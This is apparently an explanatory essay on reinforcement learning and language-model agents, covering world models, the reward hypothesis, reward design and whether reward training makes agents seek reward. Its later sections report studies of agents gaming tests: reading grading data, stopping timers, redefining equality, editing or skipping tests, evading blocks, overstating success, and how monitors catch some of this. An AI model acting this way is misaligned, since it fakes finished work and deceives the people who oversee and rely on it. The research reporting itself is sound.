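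The first result is that an optimal policy never thinks. Having k thoughts before an action would multiply the value of taking that action at once by γᵏ, which lowers it when the discount factor γ is below 1. Thinking can therefore only help an agent that isn't optimal yet.

The second result explains when learning will favour a thought. If a thought leads from τ to τ′, policy improvement chooses it only if

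γ v(s, τ′) > q(s, τ, a) for every ordinary action a

The left side is the value of having the thought and then carrying on as before. The right side is the value of taking action *a* immediately. So the agent must already behave better in some thought states than in others, and thinking moves it into a better one.

Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time if it answers at once and 80% of the time after 100 tokens of working. With a discount factor of 0.999 per token, working first has a value of 0.999¹⁰⁰ × 0.8 = 0.72, much more than 0.30. With a discount factor of 0.99, its value is only 0.29, so the model should answer at once.

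The claim that optimal agents don't think has little bearing on language models, for two reasons. Developers usually train these models with a discount factor of 1, so a later reward counts as much as an immediate one. The proof also assumes the policy can be any function, including one that produces the right answer immediately, whereas a real network does a limited amount of computation per token and may need the intermediate steps.

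The third result comes closest to solving the puzzle. Let p₀ be the chance of reaching the goal without a useful thought, p₁ the chance after one, and p_c the chance that the agent has that thought in the first place. In tasks with a single goal and no randomness in the environment, Hanna and Corrado show that thinking lowers a bound on how hard the reward is to find if

p_c × p₁ > p₀

For a network with random weights, p_c is close to zero, and thoughts only add useless options. Pretraining on human text can raise both p_c and p₁. If a model has the useful thought 10% of the time and then succeeds 50% of the time, its chance of succeeding this way is 5%, compared with 1% without the thought.

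Hanna and Corrado tested whether language models meet the second condition by asking 11 of them to add five four-digit numbers. In one version, the prompt also contained the correct running totals, leaving only the last addition. This raised every model's accuracy, for example from 5% to 96% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 0% to 49% for a Llama model of similar size. The result confirms that good thoughts help, though improvement was expected because these thoughts contained most of the answer. The test doesn't measure p_c, because the researchers, not the models, wrote the thoughts.

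Their second experiment is more informative, because the agent had to find the thoughts itself. It moved around a 5 × 5 grid and could also output the thoughts "A" and "B", which had no effect on the grid. In pretraining, it imitated a player who output A before heading for the lower right corner and B before heading for the upper left. The researchers then used REINFORCE to train it on a new task, rewarding it only for visiting the lower right corner and then the upper left. The pretrained agent learned this quickly, and in the run they examined, it output A, walked to the lower right, output B and walked to the upper left. Agents without pretraining never learned the task, whether or not they could output letters. A pretrained agent that couldn't output letters learned much more slowly. It found that a few steps down could also trigger the habit of walking to the lower right.

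The letters switched on skills the agent already had but contained no predictions, so this kind of thinking is not planning in Sutton's sense. When a coding agent writes that deleting a file will break the build, it is making a prediction, which is useful for planning only if it is reliable.

### Sutton's objection

"World model" here means a transition model, which predicts what will follow from an action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that the term can mean many things, from video generators to learned simulators.

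Sutton denies that language models have a world model. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they predict what a person would say, not what will happen. With a real model of the world, "you predict and then you see what happens", so what happens shows whether the prediction was right. Patel objected that you can ask a language model what a user is likely to say next. Sutton replied that it will answer, but it won't be surprised if something else happens.

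The first part of the argument is too strong. A lot of text records what happened as well as what people said about it. For example, a saved terminal session contains commands and their output, and a model can't predict that output well without learning something about what the commands do.

Sutton's claim about surprise is better supported. GRPO trains the model only on the words it wrote. If an agent expects the tests to pass and they fail, it may get a lower reward, but nothing directly corrects its expectation. *WMLLM* (2026) proposes a remedy for agents that search for good solutions to optimization problems. The agent must predict the consequences of a candidate solution before trying it, and the prediction error becomes part of the training signal. This is close to what Sutton means by surprise, although the error changes the weights only during training.

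### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent must contain a model of its world. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent always sees the full state and doesn't choose its actions at random. Its goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

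Suppose we want to know the probability p that pressing a button lights a lamp. We give the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can turn left first and then light the lamp on at most r of its next 100 presses, or turn right first and then light it on more than r. The agent can't change p, so it can only pick the more likely outcome, and its first move shows which one it picked. If p is 0.3, a perfect agent turns right for every r up to 29 and left from 30 on. We get p from the switch at 30 out of 100. By repeating this for every state, action and result, we can recover the whole transition model from the agent's choices.

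An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the two outcomes are about equally likely, which blurs the switch. The error of the recovered probability p̂ is at most

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error can be as large as 0.075. With n = 10,001, the limit falls to 0.0075. The error can be larger relative to p when events are rare. For p = 0.001 and n = 101, it can reach 0.0047, nearly five times p itself, so an agent could meet the theorem's conditions without knowing that the event can happen. The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results, because they need to know which action is best but not how likely it is to work.

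Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a small random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The recovered probabilities were still close to the true ones on average, and became more accurate as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

The proof makes the conclusion less surprising, because an agent that always picks the likelier of two outcomes determined by p must contain p in some form. Real tasks seldom require this. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and a coding agent that can run the tests doesn't have to predict their result. The lamp goal does require prediction, because the agent has to commit to a choice before the first press.

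The theorem also doesn't establish that the agent uses a model to plan, only that someone could extract one from its behaviour. Its conditions don't fit an agent browsing the web, which sees one page of a world that keeps changing. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by the team behind the Qwen models, cites the theorem as establishing that general-purpose agents need world models. Richens and colleagues didn't prove this for the kind of agents the team builds.

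*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the conditions. The theorem still holds for agents that choose at random, as long as δ is below one half, and for agents that see only part of the state. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true state and the agent can reach a goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that if goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A time limit might also break the result, because the proof lets the agent wander at random until it happens to reach the button.

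### How well language models simulate their environments

A more direct approach is to ask a language model what an environment will do and compare its prediction with the real result. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, did this with five text environments: ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, WebShop, TextWorld (a set of text adventures) and StableToolBench (responses from online tools). The table shows how often the prediction matched the real response exactly.

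| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Same, three examples | Small Qwen model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 65% | 77% | 99.9% |
| ScienceWorld | 57% | 73% | 99% |
| TextWorld | 18% | 49% | 71% |
| WebShop | 59% | 57% | 79% |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 0% | 49% |

The trained model had only 7 billion parameters, so predicting these environments doesn't take a very large network. Exact matching counts a correct prediction as wrong if it is worded differently. GPT-5's score on TextWorld rose from 9% to 44% after it saw three examples, which suggests that much of its trouble was with the expected form of the answer.

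Planning needs a series of good predictions. If each is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, 20 in a row are all right only 36% of the time. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes experiments with computer-using agents in which models identified the next state fairly reliably but did much worse at planning a whole procedure.

Li and colleagues measured this by letting agents work inside the trained simulator and then replaying their actions in the real environment. In ALFWorld, the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as agents working directly in the real environment, but in WebShop only 67% as often. The simulator could learn how a shop responds to a click, but it couldn't predict which products a search would return. When the researchers supplied real search results at the start, GPT-4o's relative success rate in WebShop rose from 56% to nearly 100%.

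Larger models have the same weakness. The Qwen team tested how well models could predict 2,170 responses from seven kinds of environment, and GPT-5.2 scored each prediction from 0 to 100 against the real response. The team's own model, trained on more than 10 million records of interaction, averaged 58.7, and GPT-5.4 averaged 58.3. That lead of 0.4 points is very small, though the team describes its lead over existing models as significant. The model's improvement from 54.7 before the training is better evidence that the training worked. No model scored above 38 on web search, while the best scores for software work and tool calls were about 70. These results don't cover the newest models, but even a better model couldn't work out today's web pages from its weights.

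Even an imperfect simulator can help an agent before it takes an action it can't undo. In WebShop, checking out ends the episode. Li and colleagues had agents use the simulator to check whether a purchase would succeed, and continue shopping if it predicted failure. With up to two checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33%. With up to four, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose only from 61% to 65%. More checks didn't reliably help, and GPT-4-turbo's success rate fell back to 26% when it could make up to 50.

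Simulators can also provide practice, as the model did in Dyna. The Qwen team trained search agents in a simulator that it could instruct to hide answers or return partial results, which made the agents search further. These agents scored 50.3% on real search tasks, compared with 45.6% for agents trained with a live search engine. Simulation without these obstacles helped much less, so the gain came mainly from harder practice, not from an accurate copy of the web. Some agents trained in entirely fictional worlds, and what they learned still carried over to real searches.

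## Can what we want be written as a reward?

An agent that practises in a simulator still needs a reward, so someone has to decide which results count as good. According to Sutton's reward hypothesis, a reward can always express that decision, because everything we mean by goals and purposes can be "well thought of" as maximizing the expected sum of a number that the agent receives over time.

*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that researchers use "goal" both for maximizing the return and for ordinary achievements such as grasping a spoon or getting to the refrigerator. The reward hypothesis amounts to the claim that a designer can always turn the second kind of goal into the first.

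*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, makes a stronger claim. The reward hypothesis is about which goals a reward can express, while this paper argues that an agent pursuing one simple reward in a rich environment will develop abilities such as perception, memory and social intelligence. For example, a squirrel that only tries to avoid hunger has to recognize good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead rivals about the location. The paper's main evidence is AlphaZero, which learned openings, tactics and endgames from a reward for winning, although earlier Go researchers had treated these as separate problems.

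TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and says it rests on repeated assertion. The criticism is partly fair. If an environment requires language, an agent that truly maximizes reward there must have language, almost by definition. But whether a learner could get that far in a practical amount of time needs evidence, and Silver and colleagues only conjecture that it could. Language models learned language by predicting text, so they neither refute nor support the claim.

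In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that agents maximize reward but argue that one number cannot represent several conflicting aims. Suppose three ways of driving a taxi score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for safety and speed. If a designer weights safety by w and speed by 1 − w, their totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two totals is always at least 5, so the compromise never gets the highest total, even if every passenger would choose it.

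The example rules out weighted sums, but not every single-number reward. A designer could reward the lower of the two scores, which gives 0, 0 and 4. Vamplew and colleagues' better argument is that an agent that learns about safety and speed separately can adapt almost at once when its user's priorities shift, while an agent that has only seen the total has to learn again.

### Five conditions on a preference

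Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identified five conditions that hold exactly when a goal can be expressed with a single-number reward. They treat a goal as a preference between histories (sequences of observations and actions) or between gambles on histories. The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who used them in the 1940s as a foundation for utility theory.

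1. Completeness: of any two options, you prefer one or are indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if you like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, you like A at least as much as C.
3. Independence: if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C.
4. Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
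5. Temporal indifference: putting the same step t in front of both A and B multiplies the strength of your preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, whatever A and B are.

A preference meets all five exactly when a reward r and a discount γ exist such that you prefer whichever option has the higher expected utility u, where

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

Here h is a history and t·h is the same history with step t in front. This is Bellman's recursion again, except that the discount may differ from step to step. The first four conditions already guarantee a utility for every complete history. The fifth lets us split that utility into Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest observation and action.

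A simple wish can break the fifth condition. Suppose a diner wants red wine with meat and white wine with fish. The preference between the wines reverses with the dish, but γ(t) can only shrink or remove a preference, so a reward that depends on the wine alone can't express this wish. The usual fix is to include more in the observation. For example, if the order slip is still on the table when the wine arrives, the reward can depend on both the slip and the wine. Language-model agents often avoid the problem because their grader reads the whole record at the end, which requires only the first four conditions.

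Limits on averages are harder to repair, because they break independence. Suppose a courier firm wants the fastest delivery it can get with average emissions of at most 10 units:

| Option | Average time | Average emissions | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 40 minutes | 0 | Yes |
| Van | 20 minutes | 12 | No |
| Half bicycle, half walking | 50 minutes | 0 | Yes |
| Half van, half walking | 40 minutes | 6 | Yes |

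The firm prefers the bicycle to the van, because the van breaks the limit. But when it mixes each with the same share of walking, it prefers the mixture that includes the van. No fixed reward per delivery produces both preferences.

A strict safety-first rule violates continuity. If no saving of time is worth any risk of a crash, then no gamble between arriving early and crashing is exactly as good as arriving late. But people who state such rules still risk a crash by driving to work, so continuity may describe their real preferences better than the rule does.

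Abel and colleagues count the reward hypothesis as their third dogma and focus on completeness. Someone may be unable to rank happiness against justice, which is different from being indifferent between them, but a reward function has to rank them anyway. Abel and colleagues would keep using rewards, but they want designers to notice what they give up by doing so. That seems the right conclusion to draw from the theorem, which establishes what a reward can express but not whether anyone can write down the right one.

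A small mistake in the reward can lead to much worse behavior. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) considers a designer who rewards a step toward the goal as well as the goal itself. Suppose a robot's round takes 100 steps: 98 in a corridor with no reward, one at a door with a reward of −1, and one at a treasure with a reward of 20. The true reward averages 0.19 per step. A designer who sees that the door leads to the treasure gives it +1 instead of −1. A robot that completes its rounds now collects 0.21 per step, but one that stops at the door collects 1 per step. The robot therefore stays at the door forever, where its true reward is −1 per step.

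Something similar happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge when researchers trained an agent on a reward fitted to people's choices between short clips of play. The people evidently liked seeing the agent climb the ladder toward the key, and the agent got stuck at the top.

### Comparisons, checks and rubrics

Developers of language models make rewards in three main ways. The first also starts from human comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score r that accounts for their choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which Van Roy calls the logit choice model:

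P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. If A scores 4 instead, the prediction rises to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. When the model gives A a 73% chance and someone chooses B, the adjustment is 2.7 times as large as if they had chosen A. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves them the same.

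The formula treats people's preferences as complete and transitive even when they aren't. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The reward model fits these rankings best by giving all three answers the same score, as it would if the raters had no preference.

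A learned score can also reward features that its designers didn't intend. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a reward model that OpenAI trained to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which also favoured answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention these creatures, and their output went into the training of later models. As a result, several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins.

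The second kind is the verifiable reward, which a program computes by comparing the output with a known answer or running tests. Training methods such as GRPO rely on it heavily because the check is easy to repeat. But the reward reflects only what the program checks, so a wrong proof can earn it by ending in the right number.

For work without such a check, a second language model can score an answer against a written rubric. An early relative is Constitutional AI, from Anthropic in 2022, in which people write down principles and a model judges how well an answer follows them. A rubric usually breaks the judgment into separate points, for example:

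| Criterion for advice about chest pain | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to call an ambulance | 5 | No |
| Asks about other symptoms | 3 | Yes |
| Uses plain language | 2 | Yes |

The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight, here 5/10 = 0.5. This is a weighted sum, so Vamplew and colleagues' objection applies to it. Advice that omits the ambulance can get the same reward as advice that mentions it but meets no other criterion. A designer can make the first criterion a condition for getting any reward, but has to think of doing so beforehand.

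### The instruction as the goal

A classical agent's goal was in its reward function, so nobody had to tell DQN to play Breakout. A coding agent gets its goal for a particular job as a sentence in its context, such as "make the export button work on phones".

Reinforcement learning had a version of this too. A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal g as an extra input:

π(a | s, g)

One network can pursue many goals if its reward depends on which goal it was given. Leslie Kaelbling described such learners in 1993. In 2015 a DeepMind team trained value functions that took both a state and a goal as input and could estimate values for goals they hadn't practised. In 2017 OpenAI researchers found a way to learn from failed attempts. If a robot arm pushes a puck to the wrong place, the learner treats the attempt as if that place had been the goal, and so gets a reward from it.

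In those systems, g was typically a position or an image. A language-model agent has a policy π(a | c) whose context c contains the instruction, so g can be anything a person can write. Wishes that are hard to express as rewards, such as "Be quick, but stay under this budget" and "red with meat, white with fish", can still be given as instructions.

Reward still matters during training, when developers pair each instruction with a grader that checks or scores the result, and the model learns to carry out instructions in general. After release, a job usually comes with no reward. This arrangement has a weakness that the classical one lacked, because training strengthens whatever satisfies the grader, and the grader measures only something close to what the user wants, as stated in the instruction.

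### Do language models have goals?

Sutton told Patel that "having a goal is the essence of intelligence" and that language models don't have one. When Patel suggested that next-token prediction was their goal, Sutton replied that it isn't one, because predicting the tokens that arrive doesn't influence them. He argued that without a goal there is no right thing to say, so there is nothing for experience to confirm or correct. In a July 2026 speech, covered by 金 (2026) in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*, Sutton repeated that the models are limited because they have no goals and, without rewards, can't judge their own behaviour.

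This description is reasonable for a model that has only been pretrained, but much less convincing for models trained on reward. When Patel raised the systems that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton conceded that such a system can have the goal of finding a proof and is "in some way given that goal". He regards mathematics as a special case, close to ordinary planning, because an agent in the physical world has to learn what its actions lead to.

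Coding agents weaken that exception. Their actions change files and servers, the results can surprise them, and their training distinguishes success from failure. In the same speech, Sutton borrowed William James's test for a mind, which is whether it reaches the same end by different means. The agents do rather well on that test. Rogero reports that when the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain GitHub actions that the agents were using to cheat, the agents tried other commands to get around the block. Which goal such an agent really has, and whether reward itself is part of it, are separate questions.

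### From the boat race to the test suite

Reward hacking has carried over from earlier reinforcement learning agents to language-model agents more directly than anything else. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could drive in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players, even though it caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race.

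For a coding agent, the equivalent of those targets is a set of tests. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3, when asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip, searched the scorer's memory for the correct answer and returned that. It also stopped the timer from measuring how long the work took. In another run, it redefined "equals" so that any comparison with its output was true.

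The agent steering the boat had no concept of a race, but all ten times METR asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics program matched the user's intention, it answered "no". People who did METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way.

How often agents cheat depends heavily on the task. METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on general software tasks, but in at least 30% of runs on a set of research tasks where the agent could usually read the whole scoring function. On one of those research tasks, o3 cheated in every run.

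*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that an agent could complete without cheating, such as searching a large log or building a data pipeline. Rates of reward hacking ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In one run, o3 was supposed to filter a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. Instead, it found a folder of grading data, copied the answers and finished in two steps. The prompt didn't forbid this, so some of these cases are closer to opportunism than to disobedience.

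DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning straight from the base model. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base but had mostly supervised training afterwards, cheated 0.6% of the time. The difference between their rates is far too large to be chance, although the two models' later training also differed in other ways. Reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to this much cheating, since Anthropic also used it to train the two Claude models that scored 0%.

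Even those two cheated 1.8% and 1.2% of the time on harder versions, where an honest solution took about 23 tool calls instead of 12. The shortcuts were the same as before. The rate for o3 rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. In chains of tasks, cheating jumped at the fifth step, the first whose result the agent couldn't check.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) examines what agents do when no honest solution exists. It changes tests in existing benchmarks so that they contradict the written task. Agents were told to follow the task, so they could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the large software repairs in which one expected value was wrong, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. These figures measure how agents behave on impossible tasks, so they don't imply that GPT-5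 cheated on half of its ordinary work.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, had agents build 30 whole programs, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature, while hidden tests combined the same features. The measure is

Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's average gap was 43 to 48 percentage points. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in program size. One agent's compiler was a 2,900-line table of the test inputs and their answers. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too harsh, because an honest programmer can also build features that work separately but fail together. The gap is better evidence of how much visible tests overstate the quality of an agent's work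 than of how often the agent cheats.

Newer models don't consistently cheat less. Rogero cites an audit by the code-editor company Cursor of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to repair software. An auditing model judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Claude had looked up a known fix instead of working one out. Cursor found cheating far more common in newer models than in older ones, except among GPT models. Zhong and colleagues also found more cheating in more capable models, except among Claude models, but in SpecBench the stronger models had smaller gaps. The problem is milder in ordinary use. The research group Transluce found severe cases of agents overstating their success or weakening checks on their work in nearly 2% of the real coding sessions it examined.

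### What made agents cheat less

Several experiments changed the instructions or the environment and left the model alone:

| Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding "Please do not cheat" (METR) | o3 | 80% | 80% |
| Adding "Please do not reward hack" (METR) | o3 | 80% | 70% |
| Strict prompt, short problems (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict prompt, large repairs (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
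| Option to stop and call a human (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| The same | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Safer grading and file access (Thaman) | Average of 13 | 6.5% | 0.8% |

METR ran each prompt only 20 times, so the drop from 80% to 70% is a difference of two runs and could easily be chance. The strict prompt that worked so well on short problems forbade cheating and also told the agent to stop and explain if a test looked wrong. Like that instruction, the option to call a human gave the agent something acceptable to do besides passing, which may be why both worked better than a bare prohibition. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

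Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, but agents then did worse on honest tasks because they couldn't check their work. Letting them read the tests but not edit them restored their performance on those tasks. Read-only access reduced cheating most for Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly cheated by changing the tests, but it still allowed other tricks, such as writing code that recognizes a test's input.

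Thaman's changes to the environment removed most of the cheating, while task success fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. The changes included moving grading data out of reach, protecting the scoring files and checking each step. Thaman expects such measures to work less well as models find subtler exploits.

Monitoring can catch some of the cheating that remains. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests, a check for edited test files and a language model acting as judge. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added little. Zhong and colleagues' monitors caught 86–89% of cheating on short problems but only 42–65% on large repairs, where there is more code to hide it in. METR warns against simply punishing whatever a monitor catches during training, because that also rewards cheating the monitor misses. It suggests using each detected case to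 repair the scorer.

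## Does training on reward produce an agent that seeks reward?

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that neither reward hacking nor reward-seeking implies the other. A coding agent that has learned to mark every difficult test "skip", so that the test suite reports no failures and the agent gets a high reward, is reward hacking. But it may be acting out of habit, without thinking about reward at all. An agent that works out what its grader is likely to check and writes its code to suit is reward-seeking, but it may still write honest code if the grader is good.

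The two agents behave differently when the grading changes. If they learn that a person will now read the code and ignore the tests, the agent with the habit will keep skipping tests, while the reward-seeking agent will start writing code for that person.

Sutton and Barto's textbook defines reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". That describes the goal of the learning process. It's much less clear that it also describes what a trained agent wants, though many people read it that way.

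### Turner's objection

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training on reward usually doesn't produce an agent that seeks reward. Turner admits to having believed the opposite while writing a doctoral thesis on the theory of reinforcement learning.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. If the robot learns by REINFORCE, the reward only sets the size and direction of a change to the network's weights. The press therefore strengthens whatever in the network led to the action, such as recognizing rubbish and reaching for it. Turner writes that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". This process doesn't automatically create a thought about reward, so the network may have no such thought to strengthen.

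Later the robot learns that the button exists and that it could press the button itself. Turner doubts that it would, because training has strengthened its plans about rubbish rather than plans about buttons. The robot would even have a reason not to press the button, since doing so would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the rubbish on the floor.

Turner argues that training can select for agents that get a lot of reward without producing agents that want it, just as evolution selected people for passing on their genes without making that most people's main aim. Training also selects for everything that goes along with reward. If the goal is the only red object in every training level, training selects just as strongly for agents that head for red objects.

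Methods such as Q-learning have been proven to reach the policy with the most reward, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. Turner notes that a real agent that explored this way would soon destroy itself. An agent that explores less may never learn to seek some rewards, just as people can avoid becoming addicted to a drug by never trying it, however rewarding it would be.

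Turner's argument is about a strict kind of reward optimizer, an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. Turner accepts that intelligent agents may care about reward to some extent, as some people do, but expects this motive to be weaker than others and to develop later.

### Where the objection stops

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. Some other agents, such as AIXI, pursue reward by design.

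Model-free training can also produce a planner inside the network. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues examined a network that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban without a transition model. They found that it formed internal plans for moving the boxes, and that altering those plans changed its moves. The plans were about boxes, not reward, so they don't contradict Turner's argument. RL², the network that learned to explore slot machines, is a more serious problem for the argument. It was trained with a policy-gradient method, received its earlier rewards as input, and used them to decide which machine to play next. In every practical sense, it pursued reward.

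The two networks probably differ because the Sokoban player could see what to do from the board, while the slot-machine player could find out only from its rewards. Information about reward was therefore useful to the slot-machine player in training. Information about its grader is similarly useful to a language model when the instructions don't make clear what will count as success.

Language models also differ from Turner's robot because they are pretrained on text about exams, marking schemes and reinforcement learning, so they can reason about a grader from the start of reward training. Turner writes that the most direct way to become a reward optimizer is to already make some decisions because of reward, which training can then strengthen. A network with random weights makes no such decisions. Turner mentions pretraining only to say that he had not yet analysed its effect.

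### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known evidence that an agent can pursue something other than its reward comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through obstacles to reach a coin. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on many versions of the game, always with the coin at the right-hand end of the level, and the agents became good at reaching it. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before.

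This is goal misgeneralization. The agent kept its skills in the new levels but used them to pursue a goal that had only coincided with the intended one in training. It is neither reward hacking nor reward-seeking, because the reward was correct and the agent lost reward by ignoring the coin. Langosco and colleagues found the same problem in a game where agents had to collect keys to open chests. In training there were more chests than keys, so keys were always worth having. When keys became plentiful, the agents still collected far more than they needed.

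The CoinRun result supports Turner's point that training strengthens whatever coincides with reward. It doesn't show that the agent would have turned down reward it knew about, because the agent couldn't have learned from training whether the coin or reaching the end of the level earned the reward.

Putting the coin in a random place in a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, but this may not work against reward-seeking. An agent that always goes right fails when the coin is on the left, while an agent that does whatever the grader rewards succeeds wherever the designers put the coin. Adding more of these levels therefore can't distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that seeks whatever the grader rewards.

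### Habits, characters and graders

Three accounts of what drives a trained language model lead to different predictions. According to the reward-seeking account, the model has learned to work out what its grader rewards. It may pursue a high score for its own sake or for some further reason, such as avoiding changes to its weights.

The habit account is closest to Turner's. On this account, the model has many tendencies, each of which helped in some kind of training task, and a familiar situation triggers the matching ones. *Select and Improve* (2026) supports part of this. It reports that reward training can teach a model to use different strategies for different problems, drawing on strategies it had already seen in pretraining, and that this selection sometimes matters more than improving the strategies.

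The third account starts from human text. In the 2022 essay "Simulators", the pseudonymous writer janus argued that a pretrained model is less like an agent than like the laws of physics. It can continue a text by or about anyone, and any aims that appear belong to the characters in the text. Murray Shanahan and colleagues developed a similar view in *Nature* in 2023, describing a chatbot as playing a role. Their example was a game of twenty questions in which the model replies that it has thought of an object. If the user regenerates the final answer several times from the same point, the model may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers. The model had never settled on one object, and it need not have settled on one character to play either.

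In the 2026 version of this idea, the persona selection model, later training narrows the range of characters. Each training example is evidence about what sort of assistant would have written it. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, call this framework useful for understanding how language models behave. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* proposes a more mechanical version, in which a motivation is a high-level feature that helps the network simulate a persona. These features lie between the input and the choice of tokens, and reward can strengthen them along with the output.

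| Situation | Reward-seeking | Habits | Character |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns that its grader prefers something new | Its behaviour follows the grader | Little changes | It depends on whether this character cares about graders |
| A familiar task no longer has a grader | Its usual guide is missing | The same habits continue | The character behaves as before |
| Training rewards cheating at programming | It looks for what pays in other tasks too | It cheats mostly in similar tasks | It may behave worse in unrelated ways, as a dishonest character would |

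The last row already gives the character account some support. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that had learned to cheat at programming also misbehaved in other settings, and that telling the models during training that the cheating was acceptable reduced this wider misbehavior. If the models had learned only a collection of programming habits, being told this shouldn't have made a difference.

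The accounts can overlap. A model may play the character of an AI system that wants to score well, since people have written a lot about such systems. In their 2025 behavioral selection model, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris treat all of these possibilities as competing patterns of thought. A pattern gains influence if it leads to behaviour that training strengthens. When several patterns produce the same well-rewarded behaviour, which one ends up in control depends partly on how common each was at the start.

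### Two sets of documents

If a reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one both write good code for a good grader, their output won't show which is which. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full report of the study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to separate them by changing what a model believes about its grader and measuring whether its behaviour changes to match.

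Simpler ways to detect reward-seeking were unreliable. Reading the model's reasoning misses some cases. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of OpenAI's o3 wrote about their grader in 30–32% of attempts, but aimed their final action at the grader in 39–42%. Another method is to include in the prompt a grader preference that conflicts with the user's request. This can work. When a user asked one o3 version for a random odd number and a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even ones, the model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. But other models recognized such a conflict as a test, and one chose what users wanted because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice.

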